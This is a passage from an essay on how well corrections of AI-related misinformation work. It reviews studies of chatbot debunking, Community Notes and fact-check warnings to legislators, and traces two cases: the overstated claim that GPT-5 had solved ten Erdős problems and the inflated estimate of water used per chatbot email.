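Conversations with an AI model had a much larger effect in a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An OpenAI model then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to each person's reasons. A control group discussed something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20%, or roughly 17 points on a 100-point scale, and had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's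 claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

The results of these studies differ partly because the participants did. Costello and colleagues studied believers, who started high on the scale and so had more room to drop. Linegar and colleagues studied voters in general, whose average agreement with the rumors began at 4.7 out of 10. Their chatbot also followed a script, while Costello's could respond to whatever evidence a person raised.

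Nobody seems to have tried using chatbots to correct beliefs about AI. The obvious weakness is that if ChatGPT tells people it uses very little water, they have good reason to check the claim elsewhere.

On X, volunteers can propose a Community Note to go under a misleading post. The note appears only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Isaac Slaughter, Johan Ugander and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts and estimated that reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because most sharing had already happened. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no sign that introducing the system had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and suspected that notes appeared too late. On a thread that spread as fast as Coxon's, a note on the third day would miss most of the audience.

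| Method | Tested on | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correction | Claims about science, many studies | Belief improved by 0.39 standard deviations | Often fades |
| Correction with another explanation | Invented news reports | Less continued influence than a bare correction | Usually measured the same day |
| Prebunking | Election rumors | 0.32 points lower out of 10 | 0.20 after one to three weeks |
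| Conversation with an AI model | Conspiracy theories | About 17 points lower out of 100 | Two months, with no sign of fading |
| Community Notes | Posts on X | Reposts nearly halved after the note | About 12% fewer over the post's life |

The rows measure different outcomes. The Community Notes row measures how much people shared a claim, and someone who stops sharing it may still believe it.

### Warning politicians that someone is checking

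Corrections can also work by giving the people who make claims a reason to be careful. *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) tested this on 1,169 legislators in nine American states where PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, had a local partner. In the months before the November 2012 election, a third of the legislators received three letters about the damage a bad rating could do to their reputation and chances of reelection. Each letter included examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". Another third received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the rest received nothing.

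PolitiFact or the press questioned the accuracy of 5 legislators who got letters warning them about bad ratings (1.3%), compared with 22 of the others (2.8%). At the same rate as the others, about 11 of the warned legislators would have been questioned. Letters about a study of accuracy made no detectable difference, so the threat of a bad rating seems to have mattered, rather than the sense of being watched.

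The finding depends on about six legislators. Nyhan and Reifler's main test gave a 2.8% probability that chance alone would produce a reduction this large, but it ignored the possibility that the warning letters made things worse. Including that possibility doubles the figure to 5.6%, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The warned legislators did not appear less often in the news, though they may have made fewer statements specific enough to check. PolitiFact rated only 26 of the legislators during the campaign, and a claim about AI that goes unchecked carries little risk for a politician.

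### Ten "unsolved" problems

Executives who post about their own products face a similar risk when an expert is reading. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists online. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the OpenAI vice president who later celebrated Rosie's vaccine, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts.

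On Bloom's site, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained one. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it, all within a few days at most. The Decoder's report changed Bloom's wording slightly, to the milder "misinterpretation".

Some commentators concluded too much from the episode. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and that OpenAI's path to superintelligence looked "ever fuzzier". The first point was fair, though finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians. The second was a poor predictor of the following year, when AI made the progress on Erdős problems that Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes.

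On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, announced that an AI model had solved Erdős problem 333 on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully. By January 4 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

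Larger results followed. A team led by Google DeepMind solved four of the problems in January, and in May another DeepMind team reported nine more, for a few hundred dollars each. On May 20 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem, which concerns evenly spaced points on a plane. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, wrote that if a human had submitted the proof to a top journal, he would have recommended it "without any hesitation". Three more Erdős problems were solved in August, and a Millennium Prize problem in September. Epoch AI now uses the Erdős problems as a formal benchmark, and 652 of the 1,217 on Bloom's site remain unsolved.

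The claim that AI had solved ten open Erdős problems was false in October 2025 but true by the following summer, so anyone who remembered only the correction would have been out of date within months.

### A bottle of water per email

In 2023 Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and colleagues estimated that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, used a half-liter bottle of water for every 10 to 50 answers. Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, explains how. They multiplied the energy for one answer by the water that each unit of energy requires, both to cool the data center and to generate the electricity. For an average American data center, that is about 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour for cooling and 3.14 liters at the power plant. GPT-3 used about 4 watt-hours per answer:

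0.004 kWh × (0.55 + 3.14) liters per kWh ≈ 15 milliliters, or about 34 answers per bottle.

In September 2024 *The Washington Post*, working with Ren, reported that a single 100-word email written by GPT-4 used slightly more than a bottle. The method was the same, but the energy figure was now 140 watt-hours:

0.14 kWh × (0.55 + 3.14) liters per kWh ≈ 520 milliliters.

The whole increase came from the energy estimate, which Masley considers far too high. At 140 watt-hours, one email would take up an entire server of the kind that ran GPT-4 for a full 50 seconds, but such servers handle many requests at once. Masley guesses that Ren measured a smaller model and scaled the results up to GPT-4's rumored size, even though only about a sixth of GPT-4 was probably active at a time. He estimates that the figure is 50 to 250 times too high. That range is rough because he reconstructed the method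 from interviews and multiplied together several errors that may overlap.

Ren has accepted the main point. He told Sentient Media that the figure was the best possible estimate at the time, and has since said it should not be used for today's chatbots. He now estimates about 15 milliliters for an average chatbot answer.

| Estimate | Water per answer | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, GPT-3, 2023 | 10–50 ml | Cooling and power plants |
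| *Washington Post* with Ren, GPT-4, 2024 | About 520 ml | Cooling and power plants |
| Altman, ChatGPT, June 2025 | 0.32 ml | Not stated |
| Google, Gemini, August 2025 | 0.26 ml | Cooling |
| Ren, average chatbot, 2026 | About 15 ml | Cooling and power plants |

Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports the objection that Google's figure leaves out the water that power plants use. It does, but including that water does not bring the total close to a bottle. Google put the energy for a typical text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours. At 3.14 liters per kilowatt-hour, the power plants add about 0.75 milliliters, which brings the total to about 1 milliliter. That is four times Google's figure and a five-hundredth of a bottle. Even this total is arguably too high, because Masley calculates that about half of the water attributed to American power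 generation evaporates from lakes and rivers behind hydroelectric dams, and would do so whether or not anyone used a chatbot.

Sam Altman's corrections have been less helpful. PC Gamer noted that he didn't explain what his 2025 figure covered. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he called the claim that ChatGPT uses gallons of water per query "completely untrue, totally insane". He was right, but the common claim was one bottle per query, which is less than a seventh of a gallon. Later he said that 38,000 queries use as much water as one almond. Tom's Guide's *Should you feel guilty using ChatGPT?* calculated that this is about 0.11 milliliters per query, a third of his 2025 figure. ChatGPT may have become more efficient, or he may have counted differently. Experts told Becker (2026), in *Is Sam Altman right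 that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?*, that companies publish too little data for anyone to check.

The old version is still circulating. ECOticias (2026) repeated the bottle-per-email figure in June. An undated flyer from the Indiana Geological and Water Survey attributes a bottle of water and the same 140 watt-hours to "a single conversation". Masley found the claim in *Newsweek* in February 2026 and, a year earlier, on the fact-checking site Snopes.

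| | Erdős problems | Water per email |
|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-5 solved ten unsolved problems | One email uses a bottle of water |
| Correction | It found solutions already in print | Far too high, probably by 50 times or more |
| Corrected by | The keeper of the list | A blogger, then the scientist behind the estimate |
| Speed | Days at most | Over 17 months for Masley's reconstruction |
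| Old version | Deleted by its author | Still in print in June 2026 |

Bloom could settle the Erdős question because his own list defined "open", and anyone could look up the papers. Nobody outside the companies can measure a chatbot's water use, and the right number depends on what is counted. Critics of the MIT figure on failed AI pilots had a similar problem, because they could show that the arithmetic was wrong but had no better number.

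The water correction is also easy to apply too broadly. Even if each query uses very little water, a data center may still harm the town that supplies it. Residents need to know how much water the building takes in a dry summer, which per-query figures don't measure.

### What corrections cannot do

Some stories contain no error to correct. Nyhan notes that telling people that climate scientists agree about human-caused warming makes their beliefs more accurate, but the surveys of AI researchers show no such agreement about extinction. A fact-checker can correct the claim that most experts expect extinction, or that no serious expert worries about it, but not Coxon's fear itself.

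Corrections can also make people doubt things that are true. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Emma Hoes, Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, and news coverage of misinformation. All three reduced belief in both false and true statements. Prebunking may have the same drawback. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed studies of games that teach people to spot false news, and concluded that the games mainly made players more suspicious of everything. A 2026 meta-analysis that Linegar and colleagues cite found instead that prebunking does help people tell reliable information from unreliable, so the question is still open.

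This side effect could be serious for AI, because someone who has read many debunkings of AI hype may dismiss the next announcement of a mathematical proof, even though most such announcements in 2026 were right. Facts about AI also go out of date faster than most, so a true statement about what AI cannot do may be false by next year.

### Practices the evidence supports

No randomized trial has tested any of the following on AI stories, but each is supported by research on other subjects or by the two cases above.

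- Ask whoever made the claim to correct it. Corrections from the original source work better, and Weil's deletion probably did more than any article about his post.
- Explain how the mistake happened and what is true instead. The Air Force's denial of the drone story left people wondering why a colonel had told it, until he said that he had been describing a thought experiment.
- Don't avoid stating the false claim for fear of strengthening it, and don't worry much about whether the truth or the myth comes first.
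- Publish quickly, in the place where people are seeing the claim, and remind them later, since the effect fades.
- Give the date, the unit and what the number includes.
- Correct only the part that is wrong, and say what is still true or has changed since.
- Where experts disagree, report the range of their views.

A short correction of the water claim could read: "Google's 2025 figure for a chatbot answer is about five drops of water for cooling, or roughly 1 milliliter with power plants included, not a bottle. The bottle figure came from a 2024 estimate for GPT-4 that assumed far more energy than later estimates suggest, and the scientist behind it now says not to use it for current chatbots. Whether a particular data center strains its local water supply is a separate question."
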